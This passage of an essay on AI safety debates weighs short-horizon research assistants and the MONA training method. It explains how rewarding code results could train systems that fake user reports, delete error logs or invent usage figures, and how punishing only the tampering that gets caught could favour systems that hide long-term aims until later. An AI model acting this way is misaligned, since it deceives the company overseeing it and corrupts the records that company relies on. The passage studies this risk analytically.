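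The chess comparison works best when a problem has fixed rules and its solutions can be checked automatically. Curing cancer involves laboratories, patients, money and other researchers, and it's hard to say in advance which of them will matter. For example, biologists worked out how nerve signals travel partly because someone had noticed that some squid have unusually large nerve fibers. A system confined to a list of relevant topics might have missed this. It could still suggest experiments for people to approve and carry out, but this would be slower, and it's unclear by how much.

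The same report answers with the example of a research assistant that does four hours of human work at a time and then reports back. To speed up research by a factor of 30, it has to do 360 hours of work in a researcher's 12-hour day. That is 90 tasks, so the researcher has eight minutes to understand each result and assign the next task. The assistant also has to remember what it learned earlier, or it would spend each task catching up. The report concludes that such an assistant would no longer be a four-hour system, since it could learn something in one task to use in a later one.

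Much of the difficulty comes from the 30-fold speedup. If the assistant made research only three times as fast, the researcher would have 80 minutes per task. An assistant can also have memory without having a long horizon. If trained with MONA, it could read notes from last week and still choose each action for its immediate reward and approval. Still, the example shows that a developer in a hurry would have a strong incentive to let the assistant choose its own next task.

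### How training can lengthen the horizon

A reply to Barak and Edelman's essay describes how a system could acquire long-term aims even if its developer only wanted help with short tasks. For example, a company training an AI to write software could reward code that looks good to an expert, or it could run the code and reward good results. Running the code is more informative, so competition favors it.

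1. Rewarding results also rewards code that only appears to work, for example because it fakes user reports or deletes error logs.
2. Weeks later, the company notices that customers are leaving or that the usage figures were invented.
3. It adds these cases to the training data as examples of what not to do.
4. Training now favors systems that don't tamper at all, but it also favors systems that avoid any tampering the company would notice within a few weeks. To do that, a system has to take later consequences into account.

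If the company next corrects problems that take a year to surface, the same thing happens over a longer period. Suppose 95 of 100 candidate systems are short-sighted, meaning they pursue only the current task and tamper when they can, while the other 5 have long-term aims and behave well for now. If each round of corrections removes half of the short-sighted systems and none of the others, about 3 short-sighted ones remain after five rounds. The systems with long-term aims then make up more than 60% of the total, up from 5%, although nobody was trying to select for them.

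The example leaves out honest systems, and training may well find those first. Defenders of the essay also reply that an AI that fakes its company's records hurts the company. Companies already spend money to prevent employee fraud, so they have a reason to look for the cause instead of just punishing the cases they catch. The counterargument is that punishing those cases makes the visible problem go away, and a company can't easily tell whether its AI has become honest or more patient.

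MONA would avoid this cycle by never rewarding the results of running the code. The company would have to give up its most informative feedback while competing with companies that still used it.
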